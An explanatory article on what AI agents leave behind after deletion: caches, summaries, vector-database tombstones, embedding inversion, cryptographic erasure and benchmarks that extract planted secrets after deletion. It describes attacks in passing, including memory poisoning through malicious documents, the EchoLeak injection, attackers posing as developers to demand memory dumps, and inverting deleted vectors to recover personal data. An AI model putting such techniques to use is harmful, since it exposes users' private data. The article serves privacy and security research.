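# What AI Agents Leave Behind After Deletion, Migration and Shutdown

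## What an AI agent stores and what deletion can mean

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. It calls tools such as search engines, calendars and booking sites, and it usually keeps notes from one session to the next. Those notes make the agent useful but hard to clean up after. When a user deletes a conversation, a company moves to another product, or an administrator shuts the agent down, some of the agent's data, computation, running processes or access rights can remain. Leftover state is whatever remains after someone meant to remove it.

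Data can physically survive on a storage medium after it is deleted. This problem, called data remanence, is decades old. AI agents add another difficulty because they rewrite what they read into new forms and then act on it.

### One address and its copies

Suppose Anna uses an agent to book a trip and types in her home address so it can order a taxi to the airport.

Anna's address first enters the model's context, which is the text the model works from when it produces a reply: its instructions, the conversation so far and the results from its tools. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), an explainer from the law firm ZwillGen, separates this context from what the model learned in training and from what the application around it saves for later. Training shapes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, and chatting almost never changes them.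 Instead, the application sends the history, or a shortened version of it, with every new message, and the model receives the address again whenever that history includes it. The address can reach the weights only if someone later trains a model on the conversation.

While the model processes the address, the server fills a KV cache. For every token (a word or piece of a word), each attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the model compares a third list, the query, with all the earlier keys. The closer a key matches the query, the more its value contributes to the result. The keys and values of earlier text do not change, so the server keeps them instead of computing them again. They are not readable text, but the model computed them from Anna's words. They can outlast her request if the host uses prompt caching, which reuses the stored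 results when a later request begins with the same text. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, says that with prompt caching, prompt data and KV caches can stay in volatile memory (memory that empties when the power goes off) for several minutes.

Next, the application saves the message. This is the source record, the stored item in which the address first entered the agent's memory. OpenAI keeps conversations that developers store through its API until someone deletes them. Developers can also send single requests without storing a conversation. For ordinary chat requests of this kind, OpenAI lists no retained application state, with some exceptions, but it does list 30 days of abuse-monitoring logs. A developer who believes an agent saves nothing may therefore still have left Anna's address with the model provider for a month, unless the developer has arranged for zero retention.

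A derived copy is anything the agent makes from the source record that still contains the record's information. The first is often a summary, because long conversations outgrow the context and the application replaces older messages with a shorter account of them, which engineers call compaction. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide *Agent memory* warns that a summary can drop a detail or keep a mistaken conclusion after the supporting material has gone. OpenClaw, one of the agents in the guide, can prompt its model to write important information into memory files before compaction begins. The address might then be in the transcript, the summary and a memory file.

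Some systems also extract facts for a profile of the user, such as "Anna flies from Manchester". This entry narrows down where she lives, but a search for her street name would miss it. Privacy law can cover such entries. Loomba and Leong point out that California's privacy act expressly treats inferences as personal information when a company uses them to profile a consumer.

To find its notes again, the application computes an embedding of each one. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred to a few thousand, that represents the meaning of a text or image. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, *a·b* / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are mostly unrelated. A vector index stores the embeddings and searches them for the nearest matches. A request for dinner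 recommendations can therefore bring up an old note about a gluten allergy, as in Loomba and Leong's example, and "get me a ride home" would bring up Anna's address without mentioning it.

The agent also stores a pending plan for a taxi from Anna's door at 5:30 on Friday morning. Workflow software saves unfinished plans as checkpoints so that the agent can resume after a crash or wait for a person's approval. AAIF explains that in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, checkpoints also let developers return to an earlier state of a run to look for errors. This requires the software to keep the earlier states, so Anna's address may appear in several checkpoints.

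When the agent books the taxi, it sends the address to the taxi company. The agent's tool log records the call and the reply, and the taxi company makes its own record. At night, a backup copies the operator's databases, which contain most of this information.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, represents such a system at time *t* as a triple *S*ₜ = (*C*ₜ, *E*ₜ, *σ*ₜ), where *C*ₜ is the set of components, *σ*ₜ gives the contents of each, and *E*ₜ contains arrows between them for copying, derivation, synchronization or possible influence. A removal request has to cover the direct, derived and restorative state of its target. For Anna, the direct state is her message, and the derived state includes the summary, the profile entry, the embedding and the plan. The backup is restorative because restoring it would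 bring back the direct and derived state.

Following the arrows is the hard part in practice. An operator can do it only if the system kept a provenance record, a log of which stored items it made from which others. One arrow also leads to the taxi company, which is outside the operator's reach. According to Xu and colleagues, a reply from the company saying it has deleted the address neither gives the operator control over the company's systems nor verifies that the address is gone from them.

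### What happens when someone presses "delete"

Anna cancels her trip and deletes the conversation. Depending on how the engineers built the product, that button can do very different things.

| What "delete" does | What becomes of the address | Who could still get it |
|---|---|---|
| The application hides it from the user | It leaves Anna's screen and stays in the operator's systems | The operator's staff, and anyone who can compel or break their way in |
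| Queries skip it (soft deletion) | The database sets a deletion marker and leaves the entry out of its results, but the content stays in storage | Anyone who can read the underlying files |
| The operator removes it with its derived copies | The source record goes, and so do the summary, embedding, plan and other copies that the operator can trace | Anyone who holds a copy that the operator missed, or who can recover data from freed disk space |
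| The operator overwrites it | New data takes its place on the medium | Someone with laboratory equipment, if the device kept old data where the overwriting did not reach |
| The operator destroys the key (cryptographic erasure) | Only the encrypted form remains | Anyone with another copy of the key |

A single product may delete data in several stages. For its business versions of ChatGPT, OpenAI states that it removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. During that time, the company can still hold a conversation that the user can no longer see. Soft deletion, which marks data as deleted without immediately erasing it, is common in databases, and vector indexes use it too.

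Overwriting and key destruction determine how hard it is to recover one particular copy. An operator who doesn't also trace derived copies may leave some of them in place, for example by shredding the disk that held Anna's message while the summary of it remains on another machine. AAIF similarly says that deleting the original conversation does not fully remove the information if a profile, a summary, a cache or another agent's shared memory still has it.

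A common response to a request to forget, not listed in the table, is to instruct or train the model not to mention the address. Xu and colleagues call this behavioral suppression. It blocks the output but may leave the information recoverable.

### What remains on a disk

Much of what engineers know about the lower rows of the table comes from disks. Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat, then graduate students at MIT, bought 158 used drives from eBay and other second-hand sources for less than $1,000 in total, and published their findings in early 2003. Most of the figures here come from the university's announcement, MIT News' *MIT researchers uncover mountains of private data on discarded computers*. They found that 129 of the drives worked. Only 12 had been properly sanitized, and the previous owners of 28 had made little or no attempt to erase anything. One of those 28 had apparently come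 from a cash machine in Illinois and held a year's worth of transactions. CBS News reported that 69 of the working drives had recoverable files and that 49 contained significant personal information.

Many of the owners who had tried to erase their drives had deleted their documents, but a simple "undelete" utility recovered the files because deleting a file does not overwrite the blocks that hold its contents. Roughly 60 percent of the disks had been formatted before the sale, but this erased little because the Windows format command of the time read every block to check that it worked and wrote to very few. On a 10-gigabyte drive, formatting wrote to 0.11 percent of the sectors, and FDISK, the program that divides a disk into partitions, wrote to 0.01 percent (Garfinkel, 2004, *Remembrance of Data Passed*). Shelat found more than 5,000 credit card numbers on one formatted disk.

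About 45 percent of the disks appeared to have no files and could not be mounted, but tools that read them block by block still recovered data. Garfinkel observed in CSO Magazine (2003) that a sanitized disk and a reformatted one look equally blank to anyone without forensic tools. This is probably the study's most lasting lesson. Its percentages describe a small batch of drives from whoever was selling, and storage hardware has changed a great deal since. But an owner who checks a deletion through the ordinary interface still learns only what that interface shows, as does a user who asks an agent whether it has forgotten something.

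The current American guidance on erasing media is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Special Publication 800-88, Revision 2), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released on September 26, 2025, replacing a 2014 version. In the July public draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) define sanitization as a process that makes access to the target data "infeasible for a given level of effort". This definition and the three levels of sanitization, which the final version keeps, both depend on who is trying to recover the data.

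*Clearing* a device means overwriting or resetting all the storage its user can address, which protects against simple attempts to recover data through the user's interface. *Purging* it makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, but may leave the device reusable. *Destroying* it makes recovery equally infeasible and leaves the device unable to store data.

Flash memory, used in solid-state drives and phones, has widened the gap between clear and purge. Flash devices have spare cells and spread their writes around to even out wear, so an overwriting program may never touch the cells that hold the old data. In Chandramouli and Hibbard's example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical capacity and offers its user 900, but user data may lie anywhere in the full 1,024. Owners of hard drives used to overwrite them many times, in some cases with 39 passes, but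 the draft advises against this because it adds very little protection. Purging relies on dedicated commands built into the device or on cryptographic erasure.

Most operators of agents rent storage from a cloud provider and have no physical access to the disks. For them, cryptographic erasure may be the only viable way to purge data, according to Chandramouli and Hibbard. It is also fast, typically taking a fraction of a second however large the store. But it works only if the operator encrypted the data before storing it, since switching encryption on later can leave older, unencrypted data behind. Every copy of the key must also be destroyed, including any in a backup or held by a third party for safekeeping.

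Anna's data share a disk with other customers' data, which further complicates deletion. The draft favors sanitizing whole devices, because it is difficult to verify that data from one portion did not spill into another. It allows erasing part of a device when different portions are encrypted with different keys. An agent's operator could likewise encrypt each user's data under a separate key. Destroying Anna's key would then make all her encrypted records unreadable at once, including backups. It would not remove a line about her in an unencrypted tool log or the data held by the taxi company.

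### The right to erasure

In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people require a controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data, to erase data about them "without undue delay". *CHAPTER III*, a copy of these articles published by Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), lists six grounds. They include cases where the controller no longer needs the data for their original purpose, where the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal ground exists, and where the processing was unlawful. The controller must report on its action within one month, or within three if requests are complex or numerous. The main exceptions cover freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. Under Article 19, the controller must also tell recipients such as the taxi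 company about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. None of these articles specifies a technical method, so regulators and courts must decide what counts as erasure. The text may also change, as White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported in October 2026 that the member states had agreed on a position for negotiations on amending the GDPR.

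### Information that remains and agents that still act

Suppose the operator handles Anna's request carefully but misses last night's backup and the pending plan, both of which contain her address. The backup is leftover information, which does no harm until someone opens it. The plan is leftover influence, because it will bring a taxi to her house at 5:30 on Friday even if nobody reads it.

Leftover authority belongs in the same category as leftover influence. The agent may still hold a credential, such as an access token for Anna's calendar or her payment account. The token doesn't contain her home address, so a search of the operator's systems for that address would miss it, but any process that has the token can still act in her name. A stored note can have similar power. AAIF describes research by Pulipaka and colleagues on "sleeper" memories, in which a malicious document or web page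 causes an assistant to save a made-up fact that has no effect at first but influences later conversations. Such a note is dangerous because the agent may use it, even if no outsider ever sees it.

Xu and colleagues argue that deleting a record, changing an answer and revoking access to a tool affect different parts of a system and need different tests. An auditor checks for leftover information by trying to recover it. To check for leftover influence, the auditor has to watch what the agent and its processes do next and list the permissions they still have. One risk can also lead to the other, because a forgotten credential can expose information that nobody had thought to delete. In EchoLeak, an attack the survey cites, a crafted input exploited a working agent's access to connected applications to pull data out of them.

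The remedies cannot replace one another either. Destroying Anna's encryption key makes the backup unreadable, but a process that has already loaded the plan into memory will still order the taxi. Revoking the agent's tokens may prevent the order, but it does not delete the transcript with her address.

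## Deleted entries in vector databases

When Anna deletes her conversation, the application should also delete the embedding of her message from its vector index. Many vector databases perform a soft deletion, which marks the embedding as deleted but leaves it on disk until a later cleanup. The delay comes from how the most common type of index works.

### Why removing an entry is costly

Comparing a query with every stored vector to find the closest one is slow when there are millions. A Hierarchical Navigable Small World (HNSW) index links each vector to a limited number of nearby vectors, so a search can move from neighbor to neighbor. The links form a graph with several layers. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) describes a bottom layer that contains every vector and higher layers that each contain a random subset of the layer below. A search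 starts in the top layer, which has few vectors, and keeps moving to the neighbor closest to the query. When no neighbor is closer than the current vector, the search continues one layer down. The number of steps grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of vectors, so searching even a very large collection takes few steps.

Every vector can therefore also lead a search to others. Suppose the only link to a note about Anna's hotel comes from the embedding of her message. Links run one way, so if the database simply removes that embedding, no search can reach the hotel note, although it is still in the index.

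To prevent this, the database has to repair the graph around the gap. One method is to link all the removed vector's neighbors to one another, which keeps searches equivalent to those on the old graph. But *Vector index*, the settings page for the widely used database Weaviate, gives a default limit of 64 links per vector in the bottom layer. Joining 64 neighbors to one another takes 2,016 connections and uses 63 of the 64 links each neighbor may have. When Weaviate introduced an index based on small clusters in March 2026, it listed having to recompute neighborhoods after deletions among the drawbacks of HNSW.

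*Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) examines hnswlib, a common implementation of the HNSW index, which marks a vector as deleted but leaves it in place. When a new vector arrives, the library can put it in the deleted vector's slot. It then collects the deleted vector's neighbors and their neighbors, and chooses new links for each neighbor from this pool. In the paper's tests, this process was five to ten times slower than a search on some datasets.

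The repair is also imperfect. In one test, Xiao and colleagues deleted a random 5 percent of a dataset and reinserted it, repeating the process 3,000 times. By the end, 3 to 4 percent of the vectors had become unreachable. Search results alone therefore can't show whether a missing entry is gone, marked as deleted, or live but unreachable.

### What researchers read back from the files

*Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, June 2026) tested what someone could do with the marked entries. It assumed an operator who treats an empty response from the database as proof of deletion, and an attacker who can read the raw storage, such as a dishonest employee or an outsider who finds a misconfigured cloud folder or a backup. The researchers computed embeddings of 5,000 Wikipedia articles, each cut to 512 characters, loaded them into three systems and set out to delete 500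 from each.

ChromaDB gave the clearest result. Its normal interface no longer returned the deleted entries, but its directory on disk stayed the same size. The researchers read back all 500 vectors using a function of hnswlib, which ChromaDB is built on. Each had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the original.

The other two results are weaker. The researchers read back all 5,000 vectors from a FAISS index, but none had been deleted, because that type of index has no delete function and a call to remove an entry produces an error. An application built on it has to hide deleted entries itself, and their vectors accumulate. The researchers could not read Weaviate's storage format. They inferred that the vectors were still there because disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion.

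Entries marked as deleted also still affect searches, so they leave behind influence as well as information. In a separate test with 1,000 vectors, searches passed through the marked entries exactly as before, and 95 percent of the neighbor sets differed depending on whether entries were marked or actually removed. However, the test queries were right next to the deleted vectors, so the difference would probably be smaller in an ordinary search.

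### How an embedding turns back into text

An attacker can search for a sentence that produces nearly the same numbers as an embedding, although no formula converts the embedding back into text. Vec2Text, the inversion model that Chakraborttii and colleagues used, starts with a rough guess at the text and computes its embedding. A second model, the corrector, is trained on many examples of how differences between embeddings correspond to changes in wording. It revises the guess to bring its embedding closer to the target, and the cycle repeats. In the experiment, one round took about 31 milliseconds and gave 98.4 percent of the final quality. At that rate, one graphics card could process a million deleted records in under nine hours.

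The researchers measured how close the output came to the original using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

| Deleted texts | Average ROUGE-L | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 500 Wikipedia articles | 0.207 | Much of the general meaning |
| 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people | 0.185 | 25.5% of person names, 46.4% of locations, 6.2% of organizations |
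| 1,000 synthetic clinical records | 0.085 | 49.9% of patients' last names, 28.0% of diagnoses, no dates of birth or record numbers |
| 1,000 synthetic patient histories from another generator | 0.290 | All age and gender markers |
| 100 real intensive-care notes | About 0.005 | Almost nothing |

An embedding evidently preserves the subject of a text better than exact digits, so an attacker would be more likely to recover Anna's town than her house number from the embedding of her message.

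The method also works on images, though in a limited way. The researchers deleted the embeddings of 158 face photographs, one for each person in the set, and compared each deleted embedding with those of photographs still in the index. They identified the person correctly in 99 percent of cases. The attack requires the attacker to have other photographs of the person, and it does not reconstruct a face from its embedding.

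### How far the results reach

A ROUGE-L score of 0.2 means that the attack did not recover most of the wording. Comparing that score with zero, the value the authors use for encrypted vectors, also makes the attack look somewhat more successful than it was. In another test, they added so much noise to the embeddings that almost nothing of the originals remained, and the output still scored about 0.073, because fluent English prose shares some words with almost any article. The Wikipedia result is nearly three times that score. The synthetic clinical records scored only slightly above 0.073, so the evidence that the attack worked on them is the recovered names.

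Those names are better evidence than the overlap. When the researchers ran the model on 200 random vectors, 42 percent of the outputs contained a person's name, but none matched a real surname in the test data. They also tested 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the live data, and recovered at least one name or place from nine of the records. The remaining entries could not have supplied these details, but the corrector may have supplied some of them, since it was trained on Wikipedia-style text that might have mentioned some of the people. Anna is not in Wikipedia, so her details could be less likely to be recovered.

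The corrector initially failed on intensive-care notes, which are full of physicians' shorthand it had not learned. After the researchers trained the corrector further on medical transcripts and some notes from the same collection, and let it consider more candidate wordings, the score rose to 0.232. An attacker with similar text to train on can therefore do much better, and the vectors do not decay while the attacker waits for a better model.

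Chakraborttii and colleagues go further and conclude that the attacker need not know which embedding model the victim used, but their test does not support this. They took text already recovered from one model's embeddings and checked that three other models also judged it similar to the original, but they did not invert those models' embeddings. When they tried the corrector on embeddings from OpenAI, the score was 0.020, which they attributed to the mismatch between the models.

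The ChromaDB result may also depend on when the researchers read the files. Chroma Cookbook's *Write-ahead Log (WAL)*, part of a guide to running the database, explains that ChromaDB holds changes in memory and writes the HNSW index to disk after a set number of them. The sample output in Chroma Cookbook's *Maintenance* shows a threshold of 1,000. With that setting, 500 deletions would not have triggered a write, and the researchers may have read files written before the deletion. Since hnswlib only marks entries as deleted, the vectors would probably have survived the next write too, but the experiment does not show this.

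An attacker with these files may not need inversion. The threat model in *Ghost Vectors* assumes that the plain text is out of reach, but according to Chroma Cookbook's *Storage Layout*, the same directory contains an SQLite file with the text of the stored documents and a log of both text and embeddings. Chroma never pruned this log before version 0.5.6, released in September 2024, and a database created before that version keeps the old entries until its operator runs a one-time cleanup. Anna's deleted message could still be in the log as readable text. Inversion matters most for applications that keep only the embeddings in the vector database and store the text elsewhere, and for backups of the index alone.

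### The legal claim

Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that soft deletion may breach the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR. They say the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues common guidance for the EU's data protection authorities, requires erasure to be verifiable, irreversible and extended to backups. But the document they cite, the EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020), covers only requests that a search engine stop showing certain links when someone searches for a person's name. It sets no general standard for verifying erasure and does not discuss backups.

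The guidelines describe a kind of suppression that satisfies the law. After an ordinary delisting, the data remain on the original website and in the search engine's index and cache, and the search engine has to erase them fully only in exceptional cases. This does little to help an agent's operator justify soft deletion, because delisting is a compromise between one person's privacy and the public's interest in finding published information, and the public has no interest in finding Anna's taxi booking. The case against soft deletion has to rest on Article 17 itself, on the controller's duty to demonstrate GDPR compliance, and on what regulators have decided about backups.

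### When databases clean up

Soft deletion first marks an entry as deleted. Many databases later rewrite their files without the marked entries, which engineers call compaction or vacuuming (unrelated to the compaction that summarizes a long conversation). How long a marked entry stays in the files depends on the product and its settings.

Qdrant's *Optimizer* describes a database that splits each collection into segments. With the values in its sample configuration, it rebuilds a segment of at least 1,000 entries once more than 20 percent of them are marked as deleted. Deleting 10 percent, as in *Ghost Vectors*, would not trigger a rebuild. In a segment of 100,000 entries, Anna's embedding might remain until about 20,000 others were also marked. It could be removed sooner, because any other rebuild, such as one that merges small segments, also drops the marked entries. A collection that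 rarely changes may go a long time without any rebuild.

By default, Weaviate cleans the deletion markers out of its HNSW index every 300 seconds. Operators of very large indexes can set a minimum number of markers for each cleanup to save computing power. The documentation suggests one million as a starting point for an index with 300 million objects in each partition. With such a minimum, the cleanup of one person's deleted entries could be delayed until many other entries have been deleted.

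Cleaning the graph does not remove all deleted data, because Weaviate also keeps data in a separate storage system with its own compaction process. In January 2025, a user named ilsg reported deleting about 600,000 of some 4 million vectors in *Disk usage for weaviate and tombstone cleanup*, a thread on the company's forum. Disk use did not fall, although the log recorded completed cleanups. Another user, in *Volume and objects size going up instead of down*, saw disk use rise from 160 to 185 gigabytes after a mass deletion. In *Storage Size Not Reducing After Deleting Content Chunks in Weaviate*, EVAi_Developer-1 was told that this is expected, because the storage system frees space only after several rounds of compaction.

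These reports weaken the inference about Weaviate in *Ghost Vectors*. Disk growth after a deletion is normal in Weaviate, and it does not show whether a given vector is still in the graph, only in the other store, or in neither. Chakraborttii and colleagues do not report how long they waited before measuring. But the reports also show that a completed cleanup in the log does not prove that the data have left the disk.

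ChromaDB operators can manually rebuild the HNSW index with a maintenance tool, but by default the tool keeps a backup of the old index, which still contains the data they wanted to remove. Chroma's *Vacuum* says vacuuming the database is unnecessary in most cases. That is sensible advice about disk space, but an operator handling an erasure request has a reason to vacuum even when space is not a concern.

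The search engine OpenSearch also keeps deleted documents in the graph until a background merge removes them, though operators can force a merge, according to a reply in the forum thread *Removing items from k-NN index*. Oracle rebuilds the HNSW index in its database once changes pass a set percentage. Apart from Weaviate's timer, these triggers depend on the volume of deletions or other changes, not on how long one person's data have been waiting. An operator with a legal deadline therefore needs to force a rebuild or check that one has happened. Even then, earlier backups still hold the old index, and restoring one could bring back the deleted rows. Any summary the agent made from Anna's message also has its own embedding, which the operator has to delete separately.

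### Encrypting the vectors and destroying the key

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a faster remedy, a cryptographic erasure method called Epoch Key Rotation. Each user has a separate encryption key. When a user asks for deletion, the system encrypts that user's vectors with the standard AES-256 method, destroys the key and creates a new one for later data. The encrypted vectors left in the index look like random numbers, and the inversion model recovered nothing from them. A better inversion model would not recover anything either, because the encrypted numbers carry no trace of the text's meaning.

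The procedure took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, and the researchers extrapolate that 100,000 would take a little over half a second. But the encrypted vectors stay in the graph, where they no longer help guide searches. In the test, searches found 90.4 percent of the true ten nearest neighbors, down from 100 percent before. The researchers suggest physically removing the encrypted vectors periodically where accuracy matters, so the index still needs the demanding repair that soft deletion postpones.

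The proposed system encrypts vectors only when they are deleted, which limits the protection. It leaves them readable while in use because a vector index has to compare its vectors with each query, and ordinary encryption makes that impossible. Encrypting a vector upon deletion has much the same effect as overwriting it with random numbers. Destroying a key makes backups unreadable only if the operator encrypted the data before storing it, so an older backup still contains the readable version, as may the spare cells of a solid-state drive.

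The researchers acknowledge that vectors copied before the key is destroyed can still be inverted. They judge a full rebuild of the index more harshly, scoring it no better than soft deletion because an attacker might have copied the files beforehand, though such a copy would also defeat their own method. A rebuild that leaves out the deleted vectors also protects against someone who first reaches the storage after the deletion, provided the old files are gone. It is slower than their method, taking 2.25 seconds in the test with 500 vectors.

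The system also produces a signed proof of each deletion. It combines the user's identifier, the identifiers of the old and new keys and the time, computes a short digital fingerprint of them, and signs this with the operator's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the operator signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. The record gives an auditor more evidence than an empty search result, and the operator could not easily deny signing it. But the signature covers only a statement about the event, so an operator who kept a second copy of the key or missed some of the vectors could sign the same record.

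The key itself also has to be erased, but a deleted key can remain on disk just as a deleted vector can. If the operator stores keys in an SQLite database and deletes one with the ordinary command, SQLite marks the space as free without overwriting it. The key can survive in these free pages, and anyone who finds it can decrypt the vectors. SQLite's command for reclaiming space copies the database into a temporary file and then overwrites the original, but it does not affect older copies of the file. Chakraborttii and colleagues recommend keeping keys in separate hardware built to protect them, or wiping the memory that held a key before releasing it. Their prototype runs in ordinary software, where an attacker with full control of the machine could copy a key from memory before the system destroys it.

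## Summaries that outlive the record they came from

Suppose the operator has rebuilt the vector index, so Anna's message and its embedding are gone. The agent's summary of the conversation still contains her address. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, reports that deletion typically edits one representation of a record and leaves its derived copies in place. Some systems only give old memories less weight in searches, so the right query still retrieves them.

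In 2026, two groups of researchers measured how often an agent reveals a secret after someone has deleted the record that introduced it. One group found a rate of about 20 percent and the other found 68 percent. The rates differ largely because the groups tested very different kinds of summary.

### Canaries in three kinds of memory

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added three canaries to each chat history they took from LongMemEval, a benchmark for long-term memory. Canaries are unique made-up strings that show whether someone can later recover information from a system. A typical one read "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829". The pattern allows about 5.6 billion different strings, so an agent that repeats a planted one has almost certainly read it in its memory.

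The agent stored each history as the user's original messages, as a list of key personal facts, or as one sentence per session. To answer a question, it retrieved the one, three or six stored entries closest in meaning. The simulated attacker could talk to the agent but not open its files. The attacker asked for the token directly, asked what the agent remembered about the user, or posed as a developer and demanded a memory dump.

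Summaries made the canaries much harder to extract. With key facts instead of original messages, the average extraction rate fell from 73 to 29 percent on Google's Gemma 3 12B and from 70 to 28 percent on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Both agents' accuracy on questions about the user also fell by about 5 percentage points. One-sentence summaries cut extraction to 2 percent on GPT-4o-mini but only to 27 percent on Gemma.

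Training a model to refuse suspicious requests was not enough to prevent leaks. GPT-4o-mini refused every demand for a memory dump. But in a comparison on 100 histories, when its memory held the original messages, it revealed the canary (a string planted to test for leaks) 66 percent of the time when asked a direct question.

### Five responses to a deletion request

The researchers then deleted the canaries in several ways and repeated the attacks. They measured what remained with the Forgetting Residue Score, the average share of canaries that an attacker can still extract from one layer of memory:

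FRSₜ(*S*, mode) = E[AERₜ(*M*′, *c*)]

Here *t* is the layer (original records or summaries), *S* is the form in which the agent stores its memory, *c* is the canary, *M*′ is the memory after deletion, and AER is the extraction rate. The results below are for Gemma and give the score of the worse layer. A score of 0 means the attacker recovered no canary from either layer.

| Response to the request | Original messages | Key facts | One sentence per session |
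|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Remove the canary from the original record only | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Also rewrite the affected summaries from the cleaned messages | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Remove the canary from every layer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Replace the canary with a redaction mark in every layer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With key facts, deleting only the original record was no better than doing nothing. The result was the same for GPT-4o-mini, where the scores were 0.20 for doing nothing and 0.22 for deleting the record, a difference well within the margin of error. These scores are low because the summaries had lost most of the canaries before anyone asked for a deletion. Deleting the record removed none of the remaining canaries, so the scores don't mean that deletion worked 80 percent of the time.

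The scores also suggest that an agent with key-fact memory answered from its summaries alone. If it had also read the original messages, doing nothing should have scored closer to 0.79. Deleting a record the agent no longer consults could hardly change its answers.

Summarizing therefore involves a trade-off. Before any deletion, the memory with key facts was much safer than the one with original messages (0.21 against 0.79). After the operator deleted the original record, the key-facts memory was less safe (0.21 against 0.00), because the deletion missed the copy in the summary.

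The zeros in the table are less certain than they look. The deletion test used only 50 chat histories, so finding no cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent. The deletion procedure also received the exact canary, so it could search every layer for that string. An operator who has to remove a fact like "she lives near the old harbor" has no such string to search for. Deleting only the original text also left its old embedding in place, but the attacker could not look for leftover embeddings.

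An earlier abstract of *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* stated that only removal or redaction in every layer reduced recovery to zero. In the July 2026 revision, rewriting the summaries also did so. The reported reduction in extraction from key-fact summaries fell from 76 percent on Gemma and 64 percent on GPT-4o-mini to about 60 percent on both. In both versions, about 20 percent of the canaries remained recoverable when only the original record was deleted.

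### An agent that never saw the secret

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) used two copies of every agent to rule out guessing. One copy received a message with a secret code, built a summary and then had the message deleted. The other, a never-exposed control, went through the same steps with a neutral message. If the control can also produce the code, the model may have guessed it or worked it out from the user's other records.

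The recovery gap is the difference between the two recovery rates:

ΔRec = Rec(exposed, then deleted) − Rec(never exposed)

The main test used 200 made-up users and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. A single question of the form "What is my access code?" recovered the secret from 136 of the 200 exposed agents and from none of the 200 controls. The recovery gap was 0.68, with a 95 percent interval from 0.615 to 0.745. The gap was 0.64 on a second set of users, whose secrets and wording came from different templates.

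The leak came from the summary. When Saleh and colleagues gave the agents a memory with only individual records, deleting the record reduced recovery to zero.

The control shows that the deleted message was the source of the secret, but measuring how much the deletion achieved requires a third agent that saw the secret and kept the message. Chen and colleagues included this comparison as their do-nothing condition, but they relied on the randomness of their canaries instead of a never-exposed control. A complete test would include both comparisons.

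### Secrets in pieces

The average of 68 percent combines very different results. The agent revealed the secret in 48 of 50 cases when a single record stated it, in 38 of 50 when several records restated it, and in all 50 when related clues accompanied it. The agent never revealed the secret when its parts were in separate records.

A further experiment showed that this last result depended on the setup. The researchers used codes made of a region, a memorable word and a number. They stored the three labeled parts separately and gave the model the rule for joining them, so the complete code appeared nowhere in its memory. Three small models reconstructed the full code in 62 to 99 percent of cases, and the never-exposed controls never did. On one set of users, Qwen did better with the parts than with the complete code (82 versus 54 percent), so these rates depend on more than what the memory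 contains.

When the researchers left out the number, no model produced the complete code, but the region and the word each still appeared in 69 to 104 of every 104 replies. A test that counts only complete secrets would score this as perfect forgetting.

Anna's address also follows a publicly known format, so if one note mentions her street, another her house number and a third her town, any model can put the address together. Searching the agent's memory for the full address would find nothing.

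### Disclosures that the scoring program missed

When the researchers first ran the test on two other models, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-medium, both scored zero, possibly because of a mistake in the test. The prompt asked each model to put its answer inside a labeled section of a structured reply, but the scoring program looked for the answer one level higher. A model that followed the instructions exactly would therefore score zero, whatever it revealed.

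The researchers had not kept the replies from those runs, so nobody can tell how many secrets they contained. They repeated the test with new users and kept everything. With the faulty format, Mistral again scored zero, but 77 of its 104 replies contained the secret, as did 78 of Phi-3's 104. Once the prompt and the scoring program agreed, the measured recovery rates rose to 72 and 75 percent.

The main result for Qwen came from the same faulty format. Qwen avoided most of the resulting errors because its replies often departed from the instructions and put the answer where the program searched for it. In a later test with this format, the program counted 137 disclosures among 200 users, but 148 replies contained the secret. The 68 percent figure is therefore probably a little too low.

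The faulty format also reversed one finding. The researchers tested whether an agent recalls a deleted secret more easily if it saves the secret again after revealing it. With the corrected format, letting Qwen save the secret raised recall in a new session from 64 to 76 of 76 cases. With the faulty format, recall appeared to fall from 72 to 55, although all 76 replies contained the secret in both conditions. The other two models showed no consistent effect.

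An operator can block these saves with a filter that compares each new memory with a protected fingerprint of the deleted secret. In this experiment, the filter blocked every attempt to save the exact secret, but the agent revealed it just as often as before because the summary was still there. The filter also required an exact match, so changing the case of one letter would have bypassed it.

### Why the results are so far apart

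One group found 20 percent and the other 68 mainly because they generated the summaries differently. In Chen and colleagues' test, a language model selected what to keep and usually left out the canary. In *AfterDeleteBench*, a short program joined the text of all the records word for word, so the summary always contained the secret. Saleh and colleagues chose this design to make the leak easy to trace, and they do not present it as typical of commercial products.

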